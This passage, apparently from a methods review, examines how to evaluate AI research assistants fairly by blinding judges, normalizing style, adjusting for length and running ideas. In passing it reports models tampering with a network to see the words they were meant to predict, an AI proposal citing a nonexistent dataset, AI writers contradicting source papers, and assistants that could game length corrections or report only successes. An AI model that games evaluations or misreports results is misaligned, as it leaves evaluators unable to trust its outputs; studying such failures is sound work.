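The readers were right 35 times, or 36% of the time, about what chance would give. They suspected some AI involvement in 53% of the abstracts that a model had written or edited and 56% of those written without one. Any points they took off for AI would therefore have had almost no effect on the comparison. Their reasons were often wrong, too. One reader thought an AI abstract came from "a well educated researcher", and another blamed a human author's complicated phrases on a language model.

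Blinding worked here, but the texts were short and the model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small. A full paper gives a judge many more clues.

A small guessing test can also miss a leak. If judges choose between two conditions, 20 guesses give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes roughly 400. In one small study, style normalization brought guessing accuracy to 50%, which is encouraging but does not rule out some leakage.

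If an assistant does better research, judges may recognize its papers by their unusually thorough experiments rather than by their prose. Evaluators should therefore ask judges to explain each guess about authorship. Even when judges guess no better than chance, the prose may have affected their scores, since a reader can appreciate a clear introduction without wondering who wrote it.

### Three AI-written papers at a workshop

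Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI Scientist papers for blinded review at *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, a 2025 ICLR workshop focused on negative results, whose organizers had agreed to the test. Reviewers could opt out of reviewing papers that might have come from the AI system, but they did not know which ones had. The one paper that scored above the average acceptance threshold reported a negative result, and its average score of 6.33 placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions.

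People selected the papers but did not edit them. The team gave the system the workshop's theme and kept the most promising outputs at each stage. It then chose three papers that fit the topic, were formatted correctly, and had code that ran and correctly implemented the idea. Sakana AI, which developed the system, writes in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that it submitted the three papers it thought were best, taking diversity into account. The scores therefore reflect the quality of the system's better papers, not its average one.

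The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers, so the organizers never made a final decision on the successful one. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, though Sakana AI points out that they could still have rejected it.

The team also reviewed the papers and found citation errors. One paper credited an LSTM-based neural network to Goodfellow (2016) instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). The team judged one paper good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. These reviewers were not blind, and most worked for or advised Sakana AI. That connection should have made them more lenient, so their strict verdict is fairly credible.

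Blinding prevented the reviewers from favouring or punishing the three papers because of a label. They could still have been more suspicious of every paper, and the reviewers most hostile to AI papers may have opted out.

The score of 6.33 still reflects the write-up as well as the experiments. To find out how much the prose contributed, the team could have asked a person to write up the same experiments and sent that version to other reviewers.

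Three papers are also too few to estimate reliably how often the system would succeed. If each had only a 20% chance of passing, at least one would still pass about half the time. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so its standard was not very high.

### When the judges assess reviews

NeurIPS used blinding in 2026 to study AI help with reviewing. For each paper, it randomly assigned a participating reviewer to one of three conditions: no AI, a language model with minimal guidance, or a language model with more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, assess each review without knowing its condition. The same person can review different papers under different conditions, so the organizers can compare a reviewer's work with and without AI. Only reviewers and authors who consented took part. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results by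 early December 2026.

The area chairs don't know which reviews had AI help, so they can't favour a review for that reason, but they can still be impressed by its prose. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) describes a comparison at a cardiology journal that has the same limit. Two editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The AI reviews may well have been better, but blinding alone can't show how much of their advantage came from the writing.

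In the closest published experiment, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) compared ICML 2026 reviewers who were not allowed to use language models with reviewers who were allowed limited use. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. The comparison probably understates the effect of AI help, because 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a model anyway.

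NeurIPS logs what its reviewers ask the model it provides, but those logs would not include questions that a reviewer in the unassisted group asked a different model. If the area chairs do prefer the assisted reviews, counting the real errors pointed out in each review would help show whether the assisted reviews were more useful or just longer and smoother.

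## Rewriting papers so that only the science differs

Blind judges still read the prose, so an evaluator who wants to compare the science has to control for the prose too. The evaluator can make every author fill in the same template, rewrite the finished papers in a common style, or replace each paper with a list of its claims and evidence. The evaluator can also leave the papers unchanged and either add a comparison group that gets only editing or adjust statistically for length and format.

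Rewriting a paper, unlike hiding its author's name, can change what the paper reports. Anyone who rewrites papers therefore also has to check that the substance is unchanged.

### A common template and a common style

Si and colleagues used both a template and style normalization when they compared research ideas from people and from AI. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one proposal each on one of seven topics, such as reducing false statements by language models. For each human proposal, an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic, so that neither group could score higher just by having a more popular topic. The study's first author picked a third group of 49 by hand from the AI system's proposals, instead of relying on the system's own ranking.

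The template had seven fields: title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. The human writers and the AI system got the same completed example. With a template, a proposal doesn't lose points just because its author didn't think to include a test case. But the template doesn't control how much goes into each field, and the human proposals averaged 902 words while the AI ones averaged 1,186.

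To normalize style, a language model rewrote the wording, punctuation and bullet points of each proposal to imitate an example. Its instructions were to replace informal phrases, keep all examples and clarifications, and never rename a method or dataset. However, it had to remove citations that consisted only of a number, and replace any version of Claude or LLaMA (Meta's family of models) with the latest one. Replacing the model version changes the method and therefore the substance, though it probably mattered little here.

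The first author then compared each human proposal with its rewrite to make sure nothing was missing. In a small test, expert judges distinguished AI ideas from human ones with only 50% accuracy.

In the main study, 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent an average of 32 minutes on each. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
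|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both groups of AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ideas, whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant. Only the hand-picked AI ideas had a significantly higher overall score, and only in two of the three analyses.

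### What the rewrite ruled out

The controls make it unlikely that the AI ideas scored higher on novelty because of tidier bullet points, a more academic tone or sections that the human authors forgot. Any remaining differences in wording would need a very large effect to produce the gap of 0.8 points, or about 0.45 standard deviations. That is more than twice the effect that two professional editors had on economists' ratings of overall quality. The comparison is loose, though, and the gap's 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.2 to 1.3 points if each idea counts once.

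The reviewers also seem to have looked beyond the prose. In 80 of the reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new.

After rewriting, the AI proposals were still about 30% longer. The rewriting model was not allowed to add or remove details, so it could not have closed much of that gap. A longer proposal gives a reviewer more places to find something new. The method names also stayed the same. One AI proposal was titled "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", while a human one on the same topic was about "Prompting with Long-Form Context". A grand name can make an ordinary method sound original, and that advantage remains if the rewriting model may not rename methods.

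The manual check covered only the human proposals. It guarded against lost content in those, but nobody would have noticed if the model had filled a gap in an AI proposal. The checker had also predicted that the AI ideas would win. Si and colleagues disclose this, and nothing suggests that it affected the result, but a checker who didn't know the source of each proposal would have been better.

Some of the remaining explanations are unrelated to presentation. The AI system generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and submitted only those it ranked highest. Most of the human authors thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared an AI system's top-ranked ideas with fairly typical human ideas. A novel proposal also may not work, so a follow-up carried out some of the ideas.

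### A group that gets only editing

An evaluator can measure the effect of the prose on scores and subtract it, instead of trying to remove it. For example, in a trial of an AI research assistant, researchers could submit drafts, and the evaluator could randomly assign some to receive full help, including new experiments, and the rest to receive only language editing by the same model. Editing should raise scores only through presentation, while full help can also raise them through substance.

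If the prose improves equally with full help and with editing alone, the difference between the two gains in score is the value of the new science. In a hypothetical trial where full help raises scores by 1.1 points and editing alone raises them by 0.5, the science accounts for 0.6 points. Without the editing-only group, the evaluator would have attributed all 1.1 points to the science. The language-editing experiment in economics compared edited papers with unedited ones, but it had no group with new research.

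The subtraction gives the wrong answer if the prose improves more for one result than for the other. A model may write a better abstract for a strong new result than for a muddled old one. Editing can also change the substance, so the editor needs strict instructions. Vasu and colleagues' instructions for their confidence rewrites are a useful example, because they require the editor to preserve the text's length and structure as well as its content. A two-by-two trial goes further by also presenting the new science in the old prose.

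An editing-only group also makes a trial larger. An evaluator needs about 390 independent ratings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups.

### Reducing a paper to its claims and evidence

A more drastic control is to replace the paper's prose with a list, which is all the judges see. To make the list, a person or a language model reads the paper and records its question, its claims with any conditions on them, and the evidence for each claim, such as the data, the comparison, the number of runs and the result.

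Suppose a paper contains the claim "robust gains in low-resource settings". The entry in the list might read: "Claim: higher accuracy on small datasets. Evidence: two runs on one dataset, 71% against 68%. Variation between runs: not stated." This format makes the weakness of the evidence much easier to notice.

The judges now depend on how the person who made the list read the paper. If a passage is ambiguous, a helpful reader will tend to record the most sensible interpretation, which improves the paper. The "not stated" entries help to prevent this. A list also has little room for an argument about why the question matters, so it suits judgements of soundness better than judgements of significance.

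A paper rewritten in a short standard format can keep much of what determines whether it is accepted. To build their AI system's ranking step, Si and colleagues converted 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models into their proposal format, which has no field for results. Given an accepted and a rejected paper in this format, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well with full papers from ICLR 2026. However, the 2024 decisions were public months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released, so it may have recognized some of the papers.

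### Several AI writers with the same research

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* does the reverse, holding the research fixed and changing the writer. It uses 51 papers published at major conferences, nearly all on machine learning, computer vision or language. An AI agent has to write each paper in full from a summary averaging 463 words, the original figures and tables, the reference list with abstracts, the section headings and any available code.

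GPT-5.4 grades the result on presentation and invented content. For presentation, it rates from 1 to 5 how well each section covers a list of 10 to 15 key points from the original. For invented content, it extracts every checkable claim and marks it as supported by the original, neutral or contradictory. A second agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, rechecks the contradictions against the original paper and its code. Only major contradictions count, such as wrong numbers or made-up results.

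| AI writer | Presentation (1 to 5) | Major contradictions per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code team with Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranked first on presentation when it used Sonnet 4.6. But it contradicted the original more than three times as often as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did with GPT-5.4, mostly in the sections on methods and experiments. A judge who saw only the finished papers and liked the fuller one would have preferred the less accurate writer. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are weak evidence about current writers, but the case for scoring presentation and accuracy separately doesn't depend on them.

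A paper scores high on "presentation" here if it covers the right points accurately, which is closer to reporting the substance completely than to writing well. Three experienced reviewers compared 72 pairs of the AI-written papers, and their preferences agreed fairly well with the scores (a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). When reviewers disagreed with the scores, it was often because they preferred the more concise paper.

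The counts of contradictions are probably too low. The researchers checked 97 of them by hand and found that 96% were real errors, but they did not search for errors the grader had missed. The grader, GPT-5.4, was also one of the writers, and a model may be worse at noticing mistakes in text like its own. This could explain part of Codex's advantage.

An evaluator could use the same set-up to compare two AI research assistants by giving the materials from both to a single writer, so that the assistants' own prose could not affect the scores. But the writer would add errors of its own, and how many depends heavily on the summary it is given. On 12 of the papers, a longer summary of about 1,500 words cut the major contradictions by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper. Similarly, if a list of claims and evidence leaves out the details of a method, whoever writes from it will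 probably guess them.

### Adjusting for length and format

Statistical adjustment leaves the texts unchanged and corrects the scores afterwards. The best-known versions come from chatbot rankings, where judges tend to prefer long answers. On AlpacaEval, a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that simply asking for longer answers could change this score a lot. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

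Their correction begins with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

log-odds of winning = difference between the models + w × tanh(difference in length ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The weight w measures how much length matters. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer than the other answer gains little from extra words. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the difference in length to zero and recalculate the win rate.

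Suppose that for one instruction the difference between the models adds 0.2 to the log-odds, the length term adds 0.6 and the instruction term adds nothing. The chatbot's predicted chance of winning is then 69%. Removing the length term lowers it to 55%.

With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, this improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

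Chatbot Arena has a similar correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. The site shows users two anonymous answers and estimates a strength for each model from the votes, using a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two strengths. Style control adds terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. It measures each difference relative to the total:

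relative difference = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore differ by only 0.02, but answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these are effects per standard deviation, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than its rival's would win about 56% of otherwise even matchups. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists. The full adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

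The site, now called Arena, still uses style control. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as an extension of the ranking model, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published ranking code, includes a worked example. But the correction does not transfer automatically to new tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena went back to ranking search systems with the ordinary model, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two more biases in votes from a new kind of contest, including an advantage for the answer on the left. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that also uses style control.

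### When the adjustment removes too much

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and often better, so a correction for length can take away credit the answer deserved. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which later extended the analysis to the emotional tone of answers, includes the same warning.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) shows how large this problem can be. GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval questions in several styles, one of which aimed at higher quality. Human judges preferred these higher-quality answers to the baseline's 66.7% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was only 49.4%. People also like long answers, which may have inflated the human figure, but the judges still preferred the higher-quality answers 58.9% of the time when the baseline answers were of similar length.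 Length control had therefore removed real merit along with the advantage of length. It also overrated concise answers, which won 10.8% of the time with human judges but 35.2% after length control.

Comparing texts of similar length looks safer than using a regression, if enough such texts exist. With the matched baseline answers, the automatic win rates were within about one percentage point of the human win rates in all three styles the study reports.

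The same objection applies more strongly to research papers. A paper may be two pages longer because it reports a control experiment, and an adjustment for length would then penalize the assistant that ran it. If one assistant always writes 12 pages and another always writes 8, the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the assistant. A trial with 30 papers also provides far less data than AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons per model. The adjustment corrects only for features someone has measured, so a clearer argument or a more confident tone still affects the scores.

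Developers can also exploit an adjustment for length. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the failures to the answers' short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps the length term small reduced this to 12.2%. An AI research assistant that wrote very short reports whenever an experiment failed might benefit in the same way, even if its developer never intended it.

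### Checking that a rewrite kept the substance

Authors know best what they meant, so asking them to approve the rewrite is a natural first check, though they may let through changes that flatter their work. A paper written by an AI system has no such author, so evaluators have to check the rewrite against the code, data and logs instead.

Experts can compare the two versions instead, preferably without knowing which is the original. To estimate how many changes of meaning they miss, an evaluator can plant some in advance. If the experts find 16 of 20 planted changes, they catch about 80%. If they also find 8 changes that nobody planted, the rewrites probably contain about 10 unplanted changes in total.

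Automatic measures are much cheaper but less sensitive. Embedding similarity turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how closely the lists for the two versions match, with 1 as a perfect match. It is good at detecting a missing topic, but two passages about the same experiment will usually score close to 1 even if one of them has the wrong result. Averaging across passages makes the difference even smaller. If a paper has 100 passages, and one wrong number lowers the similarity of its passage to 0.97 while the others stay at 1, the average is 0.9997.

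Similarity scores can also miss changes in qualifiers. In the hedged rewrites by Vasu and colleagues, hedges were about nine times as common as in the originals, yet the average similarity was 0.998. A measure based on word frequencies gave 0.993. The factual-consistency score, from a model that estimates whether one text supports another, was more sensitive, at 0.895. It could reflect a change made across the whole paper, but one false sentence among 300 would still barely lower it.

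So a low average similarity is enough to reject a rewrite, but one that scores close to 1 still needs checking. Listing the individual changes is more useful. A simple program can compare every number in the two versions, and an automatic check of this kind eliminated the planted errors in Nguyen and Bagci's experiment with an AI writer. The program could also flag any change to words such as "only", "most", "up to" and "may". It would miss a correct number attached to the wrong dataset, but a claim-by-claim comparison like the one in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* could catch that.

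Experts then need to read only the sentences that changed. In Vasu and colleagues' rewrites, 57 to 80% of the sentences were identical to the originals, depending on the version, so this would save experts much of the work.

### Repairs, lost merit and a favoured style

Even a careful rewrite can treat papers unequally, most seriously by repairing weak work. One reviewer in the study by Si and colleagues complained that an AI proposal did not explain how to calculate a weighted sum. If a rewriting model had supplied a plausible formula, it would have removed a real flaw, and a check for missing content alone would not have caught the change. Checks therefore have to look for additions as well as losses. The instructions should also tell the model to leave vague passages vague, which it would not usually do.

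Rewriting can also remove merit. If one assistant explains a difficult proof well and another explains it badly, a common style may make both explanations mediocre. This is acceptable only if the evaluator cares about the science alone. An evaluator who also wants to compare the writing can have one group of judges score the original papers and another group score the rewrites. If the first assistant leads by 0.7 points with the originals and by 0.3 with the rewrites, presentation probably accounts for much of its lead, as long as the rewriting did not damage the science.

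Finally, a language model that rewrites papers into a common style will probably change text from its own model family less than text from people or a competitor's model, so the competitor's papers are more likely to be damaged. If the AI reviewer belongs to the same family as the rewriter, it may also prefer the resulting style.

A small comparison by Dubois and colleagues suggests that such a preference exists but is often modest. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4's, while the two other judges gave them 32.7% and 28.2%. Some of this gap was due to general leniency, because Mistral Large also gave Claude 3 Opus a higher win rate than Claude gave itself. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

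A preference of that size could still decide a close contest between two AI research assistants. The simplest precaution is to repeat the rewriting with a second model from a different developer, using only models that had no part in producing the papers. If the assistants' ranking changes with the rewriting model, the scores are too sensitive to style to rank them.

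## Carrying out research ideas before judging them

Presentation affects how readers judge a proposal more than how they judge any other research text, because they have no results to check its claims against, and a bad method can sound as good as a good one.

Judges often assume that an idea will work when they score it. In the earlier study of idea novelty, one reviewer wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". A score given on that basis measures how good the paper would be if the idea worked, with little allowance for the chance that it doesn't. Style normalization doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to carry out an idea to find out whether it works.

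### A hundred hours per idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 43 ideas from the earlier study, 19 by human experts and 24 by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each researcher which topics they preferred, then randomly assigned them an idea from those topics. The researchers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written it.

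They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and handed in code and a short paper of at least four pages. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and Si and colleagues checked the changes. Then 58 experts, who didn't know the source of the ideas either, wrote 181 reviews, spending an average of 52 minutes on each.

The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas. The first effectiveness score is a prediction, and the second is a judgement of the actual results.

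| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra drop for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas went from leading on all four measures to trailing on all four. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the other ideas on each measure, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025.

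But the human ideas' final lead is not significant on any measure when each idea counts once (p-values from 0.18 to 0.59). It is significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but that analysis overstates the evidence because the four or five reviews of one project all share that project's peculiarities. So the study shows that experts who judged the ideas on paper overrated the AI ones more than the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 on the review form means "Ok but not good enough".

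### Comparing an idea with itself

Ideas vary a lot in quality, so the averages of two small groups of ideas are noisy. Paired scoring can reduce the noise by subtracting each idea's score before execution from its score after. Anything that raises or lowers both scores of an idea by the same amount, such as a dull topic, then cancels out. If the scores at both stages have the same standard deviation s, and r is the correlation between them, then:

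standard deviation of the change = s × √(2 − 2r)

With a correlation of 0.8, the change is 0.63 times as variable as a single score, so a trial needs 40% as many ideas to detect a difference of the same size. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing doesn't affect the noise. With no correlation, the change is 1.41 times as variable, so pairing adds noise.

Si and colleagues say that pairing removed the variation between ideas, but their own correlations suggest that it removed very little. Effectiveness scores before and after execution correlated at 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. The paired test had more power here because the difference it tested was larger. On effectiveness, the AI ideas led by 1.17 points before execution and the human ideas led by 0.66 points after it, so the AI ideas' scores dropped by 1.83 points more.

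The weak correlations suggest that experts' scores for a proposal hardly predict how reviewers will rate the finished project. But with only 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and noise in the reviews would make any real correlation look weaker.

The drop in effectiveness is probably also overstated. In the earlier study, expected effectiveness averaged about 5.5 for all the AI ideas and 5.1 for all the human ones. The ideas in the execution study started further apart, at 6.00 and 4.83, probably in part because of luck with reviewers, which new reviewers would not repeat. Measured from the averages of the full sets, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by about 0.35. The extra drop for the AI ideas is then about 1 point, which is still large but less than 1.83.

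### What misled the judges

The earlier study had already put every proposal into the same style, so smoother prose is unlikely to explain much of the AI ideas' early lead, and the judges were mostly misled by plausible content.

For example, one AI proposal included an experiment on a dataset that does not exist. Six others promised evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. An early reviewer thought the native speakers could be a major contribution of one project, and a later reviewer criticized that project for having no manual evaluation. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the main result, so such promises explain only a small part of the drop.

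More of it probably came from seeing the results. Reviewers of the finished papers paid much more attention to performance, missing comparisons and computing costs. One complained that an AI-proposed method "does not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach".

The planned experiments are part of a proposal's substance, so even perfect style normalization would keep them. But a proposed study with native speakers impresses judges much as polished writing does, even when nobody can afford to run it.

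Several other features of the study could have affected the scores:

- Different reviewers judged the two stages. If the second panel had simply been harsher, the human ideas should have fallen too, but they held steady on three of the four measures.
- The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, against 113). But reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea.
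- Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish. One had an idea that was too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them really gave up because their idea was hopeless, the surviving projects would look better than they should.

The final scores also came from people reading papers, so a researcher who writes well could have raised the score of a weak method. Random assignment should spread good writers fairly evenly over the two groups, and the AI system wrote none of the papers, so its own prose could not have raised its scores. But 4.13 and 4.78 are still readers' opinions of effectiveness, and replicating the finished results would test effectiveness more directly.

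### Predicting the result instead

Paying the 43 researchers $20 an hour, plus $600 for finishing, cost about $115,000. A good prediction of the results would cost much less.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts or models could tell which of two published ideas had performed better on benchmarks. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The experts often favored mathematically complex ideas that didn't work. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and able to search older papers was right 64.4% of the time, or seven more pairs than the experts. It reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, while ordinary models of the time did no better than chance.

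Wen and colleagues also tested their system on the execution study, pairing each idea with the baseline it was supposed to beat. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Models from 2026 can predict some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight machine learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new scores from each idea and its code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, explaining 49% of the variation and predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Kimi K3 did worst, with 13% and 69%. Half of the ideas were meant to make the score worse, so the direction was probably easier to predict than for ordinary proposals, which all aim to improve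 the score.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions less extreme than the outcomes. The same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were if anything slightly too large.

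Choosing which new experiment to run is harder. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language technology and asked them for small follow-up experiments. The models set a threshold for each experiment, stated the probability that it would pass, and ranked their own proposals. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, because a study that runs only the favourites cannot show whether the rejected ideas would have worked.

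The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual success rate. But a second copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, forecast about as well. A model's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first was the most valuable about as often. AI models judged the value of every experiment, so the 38% may partly reflect preferences that the models share.

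Predicting which proposals experts will prefer is different from predicting which will work. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared proposals without knowing who wrote them, and AI judges agreed with their overall preferences 60 to 73% of the time. Even a judge that always agreed with them would only reproduce opinions formed before anyone ran an experiment, and in the execution study such opinions predicted results poorly.

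### Running ideas automatically

Automated execution can remove the reader from the evaluation, because the outcome is a benchmark result. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs it on many processors at once. They applied it to training a small language model faster and making another model better at mathematics. Up to about 90% of the ideas produced a valid result when the same model proposed them and wrote the code.

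In the mathematics task, the starting method solved 48.0% of the problems. Ideas from three models averaged roughly 45 to 46%, so the typical idea made the method worse. The best idea reached 69.4%, slightly above the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task (68.8%). In the other task, the best idea cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

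The 69.4% is the best of hundreds of results on the same test problems, so part of it may be luck. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also work on other datasets or with larger models. Cheating can also raise a benchmark score, even though good writing can't. During development, models repeatedly changed the network in ways that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict, so the researchers had to lock the evaluation code.

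*IdeaScientist* (2026) also objects that the result of carrying out an idea depends on the implementer's skill as well as the idea's quality. In the mathematics task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. In a separate test by Bansal and colleagues, however, two models carried out the same 66 ideas, and 58 of them gave nearly the same result with either model. Precise ideas seem to depend less on the implementer. *HARPA* (2025) found that an automated agent succeeded nearly twice as often with proposals designed to be testable as with those from an ordinary AI idea generator. Evaluators should therefore give all the ideas in a comparison to the same implementer, and report crashed runs separately from methods that ran but failed.

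The number of failed ideas also matters, because an assistant that shows only its successes looks far better than one that reports everything it tried, even if their ideas are equally good. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes trying about ten ideas for each success and cites another system whose roughly 5,000 ideas led to 21 real innovations.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the human execution study with a newer model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, found no later results. We therefore don't know whether experts still overrate AI ideas more than human ones, but some related abilities have clearly improved.

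The strongest evidence of improvement concerns choosing experiments for a fixed problem. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research tasks. Each model or expert only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while one fixed AI agent wrote all the code, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score.

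These tasks came with a clear measure of success, which most research proposals lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure in four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though the drop is not significant with so few tasks. They also found no experiment in the models' or the experts' official submissions that introduced a completely new component.

The results are less favourable for open-ended proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reviewers rated proposals by six models, most of them small or cheap, alongside papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored 12.5 points higher than the papers on presentation but 9 points lower on expected success.

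In the earlier study, by contrast, experts had expected AI ideas to work at least as well as human ones. The reviewers may have become more sceptical, or the human ideas may have been stronger, since they now came from research that people had chosen to finish and publish, whereas before people had mostly thought of them on the spot. The reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so prejudice could explain some of the gap. Nobody carried out the proposals, so their expected success is still a prediction.

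Judging proposals one at a time can also hide how alike they are. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas connected separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the published ones. One such proposal may well seem original to a reader who hasn't seen the others.

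## Replication and recomputation as ground truth

Even after researchers have carried out an idea, people usually judge it by reading a paper about it. An evaluator can depend less on readers by testing the paper's claims directly, which means recomputing its numbers, rebuilding its experiment or collecting new data. These tests come much closer than review scores to ground truth, an outcome that settles whether a claim holds however the paper is written. But a person or a model still has to read the paper to decide what it claims, and often has to judge whether the test succeeded.

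### Five ways to check a claim

Rerunning the original code on the original data is reproduction. Rebuilding the experiment independently and testing the claim on new data are both forms of replication. The table also lists two other checks, one that requires far fewer resources and one that applies only to mathematics.

| Check | What a pass shows | Main cost | How presentation can still matter |
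|---|---|---|---|
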